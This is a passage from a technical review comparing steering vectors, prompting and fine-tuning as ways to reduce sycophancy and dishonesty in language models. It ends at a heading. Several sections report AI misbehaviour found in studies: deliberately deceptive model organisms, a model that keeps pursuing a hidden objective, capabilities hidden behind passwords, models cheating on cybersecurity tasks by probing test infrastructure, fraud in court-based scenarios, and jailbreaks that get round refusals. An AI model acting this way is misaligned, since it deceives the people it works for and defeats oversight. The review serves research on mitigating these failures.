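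It is important to know whether steering against sycophantic agreement also reduces factual agreement, but Buchan's experiment is a weak test of this. Buchan built the vector from agreement and disagreement of every kind, without separating sycophantic agreement from factual agreement. A vector built from the contrast between those two would be a fairer test. It is also unclear what the subspaces show, because the sycophantic group concerned pets, drinks and seasons, while the factual group concerned vaccines, evolution and the climate. The model might represent these subjects differently but represent both kinds of agreement in the same way. Comparisons with random divisions that mix the subjects can't rule this out.

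Buchan limits the claim to the residual stream and notes that individual attention heads may allow finer control. Genadi and colleagues provide some support for this, as they found that steering heads reduced capitulation much more than steering the residual stream did. They did not test whether the heads also control agreement with users who are right.

### Borrowing a sceptic's vector

Another approach is to build the vector from something other than agreement and disagreement. A good judge disputes claims only when there is reason to, so a vector for that role might reduce deference without making the model contrary. Kelkar and colleagues tested ready-made vectors for three doubting or scrutinising roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. The vectors came from the models' answers while playing each role, with no examples labelled as sycophantic. The team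 still needed sycophancy questions to choose the steering strengths.

On average, the three vectors achieved 68% of a purpose-built sycophancy vector's reduction in the log-odds of the sycophantic answer on Gemma, and 98% on Qwen. This measure overstates the vectors' effect on Qwen. Random vectors at the same strength as the purpose-built one achieved 56% of its reduction there, and the Judge vector achieved 86% but reduced the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the purpose-built vector. The Gemma results are better evidence that vectors built for other purposes reduce sycophancy. Random vectors did little on Gemma, while the Skeptic vector reduced the share of sycophantic answers by 9.6 points, compared with 8.9 for the purpose-built vector.

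The original abstract by Kelkar and colleagues also reported that the role vectors, unlike the purpose-built one, kept the model accurate when the user was right. That would have directly addressed the problem Buchan found, but the later version of the study no longer supports it. The team had given Qwen eight true and eight false claims and scored the answers by keyword search. The Judge vector scored 14 out of 16, the Skeptic vector 13 and the purpose-built vector 9. But the search misclassified many answers, including one that explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, which it labelled as hedging. When an AI reviewer checked whether each answer contained the correct fact, these three vectors and the unsteered model all scored 16 out of 16. The Devil's Advocate vector scored 13, with three answers unclear.

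These perfect scores are consistent with Buchan's result. If a vector made a model reject 14.3% of true statements, the model would still accept all eight true claims 29% of the time. The reviewer also gave credit to any answer that contained the right fact, even if the answer was misleading about whether it agreed with the user, whereas Buchan scored the yes-or-no answer. The reviewer knew which vector had produced each answer. More than two-thirds of the saved answers reached a 500-character limit, so any errors after that point were not saved.

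A role's name also doesn't reliably predict what its vector does. Adding the Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen it was subtracting them that reduced it. Vectors for agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy. All the role vectors were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built vector, so very different directions can reduce sycophancy by similar amounts. The original abstract concluded that sycophancy is a property of the model's persona rather than a single steerable direction. The later version is more careful and notes that vectors pointing in different directions can still work through the same mechanism later in the model's computation.

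### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a vector can separate sycophantic from genuine agreement. They sorted answers by whether the user's claim was true, and also labelled praise of the user, whether or not the claim was correct. In the models they tested, the three behaviours had distinct directions, and steering could strengthen or weaken each largely independently of the others.

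A difference in method probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Buchan's result. Buchan grouped all agreement together, while Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguished the two kinds before computing anything. The layer may matter too, since in Qwen3-30B the two kinds separated only after the early layers. Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, where the effect was largest, and found the same lack of specificity at layer 16. Steering at layer 24 had almost no effect, so choosing a deeper layer is not a simple fix.

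Labels of this kind require a known right answer, so they suit arithmetic and matters of fact but not the opinion questions in Buchan's sycophantic group. Those questions have no correct answer, and agreement could be deference or a real preference. Similarly, Vennemeyer and colleagues did not distinguish deserved praise from flattery in this study, so a vector that suppresses praise may also stop a model from telling people that their work is good.

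### Yielding to pressure and yielding to evidence

Reducing sycophancy may also make a model slower to accept good arguments. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests this with two-turn conversations. The model answers a question, then receives either unsupported pressure or genuine evidence. Both training and run-time interventions often improved the model's response to one but worsened its response to the other, even when the researchers optimised for both.

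The two behaviours also relied on some of the same neurons and attention heads, and their steering directions were positively aligned, so steering against one partly steers against the other. Removing the shared part of the vectors made steering on TruthfulQA questions modestly more selective, especially in attention heads, but the gains depended on the model.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds a similar link by comparing how often different models adopt an answer suggested by the user and how often they adopt the same answer from a more credible source. In half the cases, the model was initially wrong and the suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% versus 78%), but it also adopted the credible source's answer much less often (27% versus 98%).

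Neither model distinguishes well between correct and wrong suggestions. Since half of the suggestions are correct, a model that adopts 27% of them accepts at most 54% of the correct ones, and a model that adopts 98% accepts at least 96% of the wrong ones. Across frontier and open models, the acceptance rates for correct and wrong suggestions moved together, including when the researchers used prompts or, on open models, steering to reduce sycophancy. A model can therefore get a lower sycophancy score by rejecting more suggestions, whether or not they are correct. In Buchan's terms, the vector would then be suppressing agreement with good evidence as well as with true statements.

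### Effects on unrelated behaviour

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for unintended effects much more widely. Their benchmark uses 18 datasets to cover nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, social behaviour, and moral and political judgement. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and ran some further tests on smaller Qwen models.

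The study compared five steering methods. Three start from a difference of average activations, as in the recipe for sycophancy vectors. The first adds this difference as a vector, the second removes the activation's component along that direction, and the third replaces that component with a typical value. The other two methods add a vector along the direction of greatest variation, which one finds in the activations themselves and the other in the differences between random pairs of activations.

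Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Raising a score from 90% to 95% therefore counts as 50%, while raising one from 50% to 55% counts as 10%. Side effects, which the team calls entanglement, have their own formula:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The average covers every dataset outside the target area. Suppose there are four, and steering changes one score by 20 points and leaves the others unchanged. Entanglement is then √(400 ÷ 4) = 10. If steering instead changes all four scores by 5 points, entanglement is 5, although the average change is the same. The formula gives extra weight to large changes on a few datasets. It also ignores the direction of change, so a model that becomes 20 points less sycophantic as a side effect gets the same entanglement score as one that becomes 20 points more sycophantic.

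Social behaviour, which includes sycophancy, was among the areas most affected, with losses of up to 76%. Reasoning scores barely changed. Steering against hallucination, the target closest to honesty, shifted political opinions by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. Only two of the 15 combinations of method and model for this target had an effectiveness score higher than their entanglement score, and four made hallucination worse.

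Honesty steering lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by up to 16 points in the experiments by Herbster and colleagues. Reasoning probably stayed stable in the experiments by Siu and colleagues because they rejected any setting that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. In the earlier example of a model choosing between "yes" and "no", a divergence of 0.095 raised the probability of "no" from 20% to about 40%. Without this filter, steering against hallucination or refusal was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

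The team also tried conditional steering, which acts only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target problem. This usually gave a better tradeoff between effectiveness and entanglement than unfiltered steering. It did worse for bias because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary instructions, so the condition triggered when it shouldn't have. Herbster and colleagues' target rule failed on Llama for a similar reason.

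Siu and colleagues suggest that entanglement arises because models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Their experiments do not test this hypothesis.

The benchmark measures sycophancy with 110 prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, but it includes no tests of steering against sycophancy. The results therefore show how other interventions affect sycophancy (removing refusals, for example, consistently made it worse), but not how a sycophancy vector affects everything else. Coherence is also not among the nine areas. The models wrote at most 64 tokens per answer, so repetition or confusion that develops over a longer answer would not appear in the scores.

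### Refusals and resistance to misuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Steering can make these refusals more or less likely, even when the vector has nothing to do with harm. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for nine traits on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, with and without added text meant to get around refusals.

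Steering alone usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests were also designed to get around refusals, some vectors raised the rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. The larger Qwen models changed more, although they were safer without steering.

Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to misuse, and steering away from it roughly reversed the effect. However, steering away from sycophancy is also likely to make models refuse more harmless requests. Li and colleagues did not report testing this for sycophancy, but they did for two other vectors. Mistaken refusals rose sharply with the vector that made models harder to misuse and fell with the one that made them easier to misuse. Turner's team also saw extra refusals of legitimate questions when they steered Llama 2 away from hallucination.

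Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely each steering vector aligns with a refusal direction, which they computed by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The sycophancy vector had a negative similarity, so adding it shifts the model away from refusal and subtracting it does the reverse. In the setting where steering had the clearest effect, similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in every model except the smallest. There were only about nine vectors per model, but the relationship was also strong in most of the other tests.

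If the overlap causes the change in unsafe answers, removing the overlap should shrink that change. The steering vector in the first worked example was (−3, 4). If the refusal direction is (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and removing the overlap leaves (−3, 0), which no longer pushes towards refusal. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap from real steering vectors, the effect on unsafe answers typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. So the overlap causes some of the effect, but much less than the correlation suggests. They propose that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers can recreate the removed part.

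A follow-up did much better by learning which direction to remove. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) searched for a direction whose removal from the steering vector would restore refusals of harmful requests, keep the vector's intended effect, and avoid adding refusals of harmless requests. They then scaled the remaining vector back to its original length. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers, averaged across several kinds of attempt to get around refusals.

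| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction brought all three models close to their unsteered rate or below it. The two Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering, because the search rewarded extra refusals of harmful requests as long as the other two conditions held. This is good evidence that much of a side effect can be separated from the effect a developer wants.

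Li and Kasneci chose three traits that respond strongly to steering, not including sycophancy. Still, they present the method as a general recipe, and a developer could adapt it to Buchan's problem by replacing the harmful requests with true statements and searching for a direction whose removal restores the model's agreement with them. This might fail if warranted and sycophantic agreement depend on the same direction, as the work on evidence and pressure suggests they partly do.

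### Tests for a claim of specificity

Most steering studies that check for side effects look only at fluency or general test scores. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) calls this general specificity and adds two further requirements. Control specificity means leaving closely related behaviours alone, and robust specificity means still doing so when conditions change, including when someone is trying to cause a failure. For a vector that is supposed to reduce only sycophancy, these imply several tests beyond coherence and capability:

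- **True claims.** The steered model should agree with users who are right as often as the unsteered model does. Six or eight claims are far too few. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% four times out of five takes about 430 separate claims in each condition.
- **Good evidence.** The model should still correct its mistakes when the user supplies a reason, and still accept deserved praise of its own or others' work as appropriate.
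- **Neutral prompts.** The vector should do no harm in conversations where the model would not have been sycophantic, which will be most conversations if it is always on.
- **Harmless and harmful requests.** Refusals should not rise on the first or fall on the second, including under deliberate attempts to get around them.
- **Random vectors.** A random vector of the same length and strength should have a much smaller effect on sycophancy.

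On fixed-answer tests with the options "Agree" and "Disagree", a vector can lower the sycophancy score just by making "Agree" less likely. Suppose it lowers the log-odds of "Agree" by 1 on each of 200 questions, and "Agree" is the sycophantic answer to 150 of them. The sycophantic answer's log-odds fall by 1 on those 150 questions and rise by 1 on the other 50, for an average fall of (150 − 50) ÷ 200 = 0.5, even though the user's opinion affects the model's answers as much as before. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) guards against this by reversing the order of the options and by measuring the push towards an answer letter separately from the push towards the sycophantic answer.

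A developer should run all of these tests at the settings intended for use. Otherwise, a vector could pass the side-effect tests at a low strength and the sycophancy test at a high one, even if it can't pass both at the same strength.

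## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

In most published comparisons, a good prompt or a modest amount of fine-tuning makes a model more honest than steering does. The strongest steering results are far better than the steering results in those comparisons, but the studies reporting them don't include prompting or fine-tuning results on the same tests. Hardly any of these studies report how much each method reduces capability and coherence for the same improvement in honesty. The evidence therefore favours prompting and fine-tuning, but less strongly than the published comparisons alone suggest.

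### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison is fair if each method gets a similar amount of tuning and the losses in capability and coherence are measured at the same reduction in the unwanted behaviour. In the invented example below, a model gives sycophantic answers 40% of the time. A developer tries a prompt, fine-tuning and two steering vectors, and records how much each lowers the model's score on a general test such as MMLU.

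| Method | Sycophantic answers | Points lost on the general test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0 |
| Prompt | 30% | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 20% | 3 |
| Poor vector, α = 3 | 10% | 9 |
| Poor vector, α = 2 | 20% | 4 |
| Good vector, α = 1 | 20% | 1 |

If the developer tests only the poor vector at α = 3, steering looks best on sycophancy and worst on capability, and prompting looks the reverse. At α = 2, steering and fine-tuning are equal on sycophancy, but fine-tuning scores one point higher on capability.

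With the good vector, steering beats fine-tuning. This vector removes twice as much sycophancy per unit of strength as the poor one, so it reaches 20% at α = 1 and loses 1 point, compared with 3 for fine-tuning. A study that used only the poor vector would find that fine-tuning was better. More work on fine-tuning's own settings, such as the training data and the number of steps, might have improved its result too.

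### AxBench and its critics

Much of the current dispute goes back to *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well different methods can make a model include a given concept in its answers. Prompting and fine-tuning both beat steering. The results were especially disappointing for steering with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature supplies a direction for steering, and researchers had hoped these directions would isolate single concepts unusually well.

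Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The gain came from choosing better features, much as the developer in the invented example gained by choosing a better vector.

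Bringing up a concept is also a poor proxy for honesty. Under one of the benchmark's templates, a response should relate to the concept but need not be fully coherent, whereas an honest answer has to make sense and be true. A prompt can name the desired concept, but a model told not to be sycophantic still has to judge when agreement is warranted. In the experiments on attention heads, for example, an instruction to stay truthful did not change Gemma's rate of wrong switches, while steering the heads lowered it slightly.

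### Models built to be dishonest

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, November 2025) provides a more relevant comparison. It used 32 "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in a known way. Without intervention, these models were honest 27% of the time on average.

Honesty fine-tuning worked best. It trains a model on general examples of honest answers unrelated to the topics tested, such as an honest reply to a system prompt that encourages deception. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter that summarises safety papers, this training raised the average honesty rate to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Honesty steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning, as did several other elaborate techniques, including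 adding random noise to the activations.

Fine-tuning alone removed about 34% of the original dishonesty (25 points out of 73), and fine-tuning with prompts removed about 52%. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that steering removed about 15% in the same study. Fine-tuning was therefore more than twice as effective as steering, but even the best combination left the models dishonest about a third of the time. According to the newsletter, none of the methods looked like a real success.

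*Spilling the Beans*, a second study in the same newsletter, suggests why fine-tuning generalizes so well across topics. It trained GPT-4.1 on just 770 examples of admitting factual errors in simple questions and answers. The model then admitted to hidden objectives in complex tasks that looked nothing like the training examples. On four tasks, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, whereas it had revealed none without this training. But the training changed only what the model said under questioning, so it remedied one kind of dishonesty without stopping the model from pursuing the hidden objective.

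*The Elicitation Game* found a similar ranking on a different problem, getting models to show a capability that they otherwise revealed only when given a password. Fine-tuning worked best, few-shot prompting (putting worked examples in the prompt) did fairly well, and steering was not effective. This is only indirect evidence about honesty, because the study tested hidden capabilities rather than lying.

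### Models that censor themselves

The artificial dishonesty in model organisms may be easier or harder to remove than dishonesty that arises in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using Chinese open models, which often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. These models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they evidently have the information.

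The team generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 for tuning and 90 for the final test. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not censored on these topics, answered each question 20 times, and the team extracted more than 1,500 facts from its answers. Another model scored the replies of Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for accuracy and completeness, and checked which facts each reply mentioned or contradicted.

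Three methods raised truthfulness most reliably:

- Next-token completion dispenses with the usual chat format. The most successful text presents a transcript in which a censored AI dodges the question, remarks that a more objective AI would do better, and leaves the model to write that AI's answer.
- Few-shot prompting places 16 earlier questions and truthful answers before the new question. The answers come from the model itself, and none concern the censored topics.
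- Honesty fine-tuning uses the same kinds of data as Anthropic's study.

Fine-tuning worked especially well on the smaller model. Over ten attempts at each question, the original model's answers revealed 26% of the facts, and the fine-tuned model's revealed 73%. The fine-tuning data included nothing about the sensitive subjects, so the original model must already have contained those facts.

Steering improved the honesty score on the ten tuning questions, but the team did not single it out on the final test. Adding random noise to the activations had so little effect that the team left it out of the main results. None of the methods eliminated false answers completely.

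### Why the winning prompts won

The success of few-shot prompting depends less on the examples being about honesty than it appears to. Casademunt and colleagues found that honesty also rose notably when the 16 examples were random chat unrelated to truthfulness. They suspect that a context full of earlier conversation weakens the model's trained habit of refusing. The benefit fell when they used 32 examples.

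Some of the fine-tuning gain has a similar explanation. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, perhaps because any further training weakens the censorship. Honesty data worked better than Alpaca, so its content contributed to the gain. But training on the Alpaca questions with answers written by DeepSeek, another censored model, made the models less honest.

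These explanations suggest that the ranking might change for a sycophantic model, which has no refusal habit to disrupt. The scoring also rewards completeness, which favours methods that produce longer text, such as next-token completion, because longer text has more chances to mention a fact. Text from next-token completion is much longer, but it often includes false statements, presented as what a censored model would say. An investigator can tolerate these statements, but a company could hardly serve them to customers.

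The choice of questions also affected the ranking. The team preferred questions that drew a mix of true and false answers over questions that the models always refused. They expect that abliteration, a method closely related to steering that permanently removes a refusal direction from the model's weights, would have worked best on the second kind.

The study's main measures don't cover general ability, so a method could have scored best while making the model worse at other tasks. The study gives us the equivalent of the middle column in the invented example, but not the last one.

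### How well the steering was tuned

*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* partly responds to these results. It attributes much of steering's poor record to weak contrast data and a poor choice of layer. Details of the censorship study give this explanation some support.

One of the vectors that Casademunt and colleagues tried came from the Anthropic study and was derived from a single contrast pair. In that pair, a system prompt casts the model as a child-development adviser who quietly plays down parents' worries. The user asks whether it is designed to dismiss serious concerns. The honest reply admits that it is, and the dishonest reply denies it. Because there are no other pairs to average out the peculiarities of this example, the vector may represent admitting to bad parenting advice as much as honesty.

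A second vector, made from a dataset of 306 pairs, had about the same effect on the honesty score. The team preferred it because it also reduced false statements, which the first vector did not. So a larger dataset was not enough by itself. But the two texts in each of the 306 pairs contain the same answer, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and differ only in the instruction before it. The vector therefore captures the difference between being told to be accurate and being told to be inaccurate, which is not quite the difference between telling the truth and lying.

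Herbster and colleagues instead used the model's own honest and dishonest answers in 50 scenarios, after building and comparing several datasets, and tested every layer. Casademunt and colleagues tested each vector at two depths, halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model, with strengths of 1 and 2 at each depth. They went no higher because stronger interventions noticeably damaged the text. The best layer for Llama-3.3-70B was about a third of the way through, which these settings would have missed, but the best layer for Qwen3.6-27B was at the halfway point. Since the censored models also belong to the Qwen family, a poor choice of layer is a less convincing explanation for poor steering results on them.

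Which tokens are steered may matter more. Casademunt and colleagues describe steering only the tokens the model generated, at least for the first vector. When Herbster and colleagues restricted steering in that way on Llama, they lost most of the benefit. But their model was following an instruction to deceive. A censored model has no such instruction in its prompt, so the restriction may have reduced the benefit less for Casademunt and colleagues.

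All this makes it plausible that a better vector would have worked better, but it does not show that steering beats the alternatives. The reply compares its roughly 60% cut in dishonesty on the MASK benchmark with the 15% from Anthropic's study, but the two figures come from different models, tests and vectors. It does not report how an honesty prompt or honesty fine-tuning would have done on MASK with the same model. Unequal tuning can also favour steering. Casademunt and colleagues chose between five system prompts, so comparing the best of 80 steering layers with the best of those prompts would have given steering an advantage.

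The most direct evidence that better data helps steering comes from work on sycophancy. Researchers can replace contrast pairs with series of answers that grow steadily more sycophantic, and keep only the activation features that grow in step with them. These features match or beat system prompts with less compute. The results would be more persuasive if they included a measure of lost capability and a comparison with a prompt that had received as much work as the vector.

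### Learning from a prompt

Because prompting works well, Heyman and Vandeputte tried to imitate it by varying the steering strength from token to token. Their method outperformed the usual steering method at equal coherence, which suggests that simple steering does worse than prompting partly because it applies a fixed vector at the same strength to every token.

This narrows the gap but also limits what steering can gain, because a method that learns to reproduce a prompt's effect will probably not do much better than the prompt, and it needs a prompt that works. Any advantage would have to come from something else, such as leaving the context free or being harder for a user to override by arguing. Their tests also strengthened unwanted traits, whereas removing sycophancy may be harder to learn by imitation, because telling a model to be candid has a smaller effect than telling it to flatter.

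### Limits of prompting

Prompts can also have side effects, which can be hard to predict. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat. Each task required the model to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Without the instruction, models cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for example by looking up published solutions. The strictest instruction, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%.

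This cut of about three-quarters is larger than any in the honesty studies above. But four of the models cheated more when told not to, and eight still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt. The kind of cheating also changed, from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, so measuring only web searches would have overstated how well the instruction worked.

Prompts can make a model less honest just as easily. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models in 159 scenarios based on real American court cases. Each scenario gave the model an opportunity to misrepresent or conceal an important fact, but no prompt told it to do so. An instruction to obey the law reduced fraud, while instructions to maximise profits or to act more autonomously increased it. Prompts affect sycophancy in the same way, as Buchan's experiments showed with the instruction to answer as a friend.

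This is a problem for a company that sells access to its model, because its customers write many of the prompts. The developer's instruction to be honest may conflict with a customer's instruction to close the sale. Steering and fine-tuning do not rely on an instruction in the prompt. Herbster and colleagues' steering vectors, for example, restored much of the honesty that a deceptive prompt had removed. Fine-tuning can also target such prompts, since half of the formats in honesty fine-tuning consist of honest answers to prompts that encourage deception.

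### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Developers can also train against sycophancy directly. The newsletter describes a method from Google called consistency training, which treats sycophancy as a failure to give the same answer when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia but "Sydney" when the user adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney". Training teaches it to answer "Canberra" both times. The training target is the model's own answer when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion, so no one has to write or label the correct answers.

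The researchers tried this in two ways. The first, bias-augmented consistency training, matches the text of the two answers. The second matches the internal activations produced by the two prompts, so it is loosely related to steering, though it changes the weights. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On MMLU questions with a misleading suggestion, matching the text raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from about 73% to about 90%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Matching the activations worked about as well.

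The side effects appeared when the same idea was applied to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's refusals. Matching the text cut successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while matching the activations cut them only to 38.1%. But matching the text also lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 95% to about 75% on a test of over-cautious refusal.

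Consistency training against sycophancy could over-correct. If the model's unprompted answer for the capital of Australia is "Sydney" and the user correctly suggests Canberra, the training teaches the model to keep its mistake. Accuracy on questions with misleading suggestions doesn't measure this problem, because the user in those questions is always wrong. Both training and run-time interventions have made models worse at responding to genuine evidence, so a trained model needs the same tests on true claims and good arguments as a steered one.

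### A comparison at equal effect

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, also summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, comes closest to the fair comparison described above. Its method uses LoRA to fine-tune two copies of the same model, one towards a behaviour and the other towards its opposite. It then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other, which cancels much of what they share, such as the format of the training examples. The method uses the difference like a steering vector, but adds it to the weights instead of the activations.

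On two sets of factual questions with misleading cues, weight steering raised the share of correct answers from 66% to 76% without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. Activation steering degraded performance when its effect was similar in size. This comparison holds the effect roughly constant, so it is better evidence than ranking the methods by honesty or sycophancy alone.

A version of the method that trained only the model's bias terms, which are fixed numbers added at certain points in the computation, also beat activation steering. Training these terms amounts to adding a constant vector, as ordinary steering does, so some of the full method's advantage seems to come from where the vector enters the model. The full method did even better, so the rest probably comes from changes that a constant vector cannot make.

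This comparison, like the others, depends on how good the activation vector was. Selective steering would be harder to outperform, because it reduces capability less than uniform steering does for a similarly strong effect.

### Automated tuning

Fine-tuning is also becoming much easier to get right. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, and gave deception and sycophancy as examples of such failures. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and data, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single data-centre GPU, and tried to improve on the result.

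The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and largely preserved general capability. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in automated multi-turn conversations that test for misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods did better than the best attempts of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

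Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the fixes improved scores on the target benchmarks without degrading capabilities. Honesty steering on Llama has not achieved this, since even the gentlest rule lowered MMLU scores by about 3 points. However, the automated researchers searched for methods that scored well on both safety and capability, and a capability test does not show whether a less sycophantic model still agrees with users who are right.

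The same arrangement could settle much of the dispute about steering. Researchers could give one group of agents a fixed budget to fine-tune a model and another group the same budget to steer it by building contrast data, choosing layers and setting steering strengths. Equal budgets would rule out a lack of effort as an explanation for either group's result. Both groups could search for the lowest capability loss at several fixed levels of honesty.

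### Running costs, access and reversal

The methods also differ in their demands on a developer, whatever their effect on behaviour.

| Method | Extra text in each conversation | Work beforehand | Access needed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A few sentences | Trying different wordings | Ability to set the prompt | Delete the text |
| Few-shot prompt | Often thousands of tokens | Collecting good examples | Ability to set the prompt | Delete the text |
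| Fine-tuning | None | Data and training | Weights, or a provider's training service | Restore the old weights or detach the LoRA |
| Steering | None | Contrast data and a sweep | Activations | Set the strength to 0 |

The main ongoing drawback of few-shot prompting is that it lengthens the context. Sixteen examples of 150 tokens each would add 2,400 tokens to every conversation, increasing the computing time and memory it needs. Providers can store and reuse part of that computation, but the examples still take up space that a long document might need.

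Steering avoids this overhead. Turner pointed out that uniform steering needs no extra computation. Selective steering has to check each activation, which adds a tiny amount of computation compared with the rest of the model's work and requires changes to the software that runs the model.

The work before deployment can cancel out much of the saving. Testing 80 layers at five strengths on 112 scenarios would mean generating and scoring 44,800 answers, which may well take longer than half an hour of fine-tuning. A new model needs a new sweep, but an updated version of the same model may not. Herbster and colleagues successfully reused a vector after further fine-tuning. They estimate a chance of about 60% that vectors survive realistic amounts of fine-tuning, so the old vector is worth trying first but still needs testing.

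Whether someone can use steering depends more on access than on cost. Steering requires access to a model's activations. The provider of a closed model has this access, but its customers can use steering only if the provider offers it as a feature. Even with open models, size can be an obstacle. Casademunt and colleagues extended their tests to three much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but used only few-shot prompting and next-token completion on these, omitting steering and fine-tuning.

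Steering's clearest advantage over fine-tuning is that it is easier to reverse. A provider can change the steering strength between conversations, or turn steering off when it causes problems, while all users share the same weights. A developer could steer only when a monitor detects signs of deception, so that the unsteered model answers ordinary questions about chemistry or code. Detachable LoRA weights offer some of the same flexibility, but a new intermediate setting needs testing, as does a new steering strength.

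## Steering combined with prompts and with training

Combining steering with prompts or training can reduce its side effects, but some combinations only replace one side effect with another. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a prompt plus a mild vector reduced sycophancy more than a stronger vector alone, and harmed conversation quality less. Training can also reduce the harm from mild steering. Using the vector only during fine-tuning largely preserves general test scores, but it can change how often the model refuses harmful requests.

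### Adding a vector to a prompt

In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat while also giving it a system prompt encouraging or discouraging each of seven behaviours. To reduce sycophancy, they prompted the model to think for itself and always be truthful. The table shows the average probability, over 50 questions, of the answer that matches the behaviour.

| Aim | Neither | Prompt | Vector | Both |
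|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Less hallucination | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| More willingness to accept correction | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| More preference for immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

If the effects of the prompt and the vector on sycophancy had been additive, the probability would have fallen to 0.53. The prompt did not reduce hallucination any further once the vector was applied. Panickssery and colleagues fairly conclude that steering has effects beyond those of prompting for most behaviours, but the evidence is weakest for the two behaviours closest to sycophancy and dishonesty. Adding the sycophancy vector also lowered sycophancy under every prompt, even one that asked the model to be agreeable, so part of the effect again looks like general disturbance. The team measured MMLU for steering alone, so the cost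 of the combination is unknown.

The most similar later test, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used examples in the prompt instead of instructions. It showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 exchanges that displayed a trait such as narcissism, and steered the model at various strengths. The effects of the examples and the steering added in log-odds, and a formula based on this rule predicted the model's behaviour at new strengths with a correlation of 0.98. The rule also predicts about 0.93 for willingness to accept correction in the table above, which matches the measured value.

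As with steering alone, adding a vector to a prompt therefore helps less when the model already behaves well. Suppose the prompt and the vector each lower the log-odds of a sycophantic answer by 1. If the probability of a sycophantic answer starts at 73%, the prompt lowers it to 50% and adding the vector lowers it to 27%, a further drop of 23 points. If it starts at 12%, the prompt lowers it to 5% and adding the vector lowers it to 2%, a further drop of only 3 points.

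### Do the costs add too?
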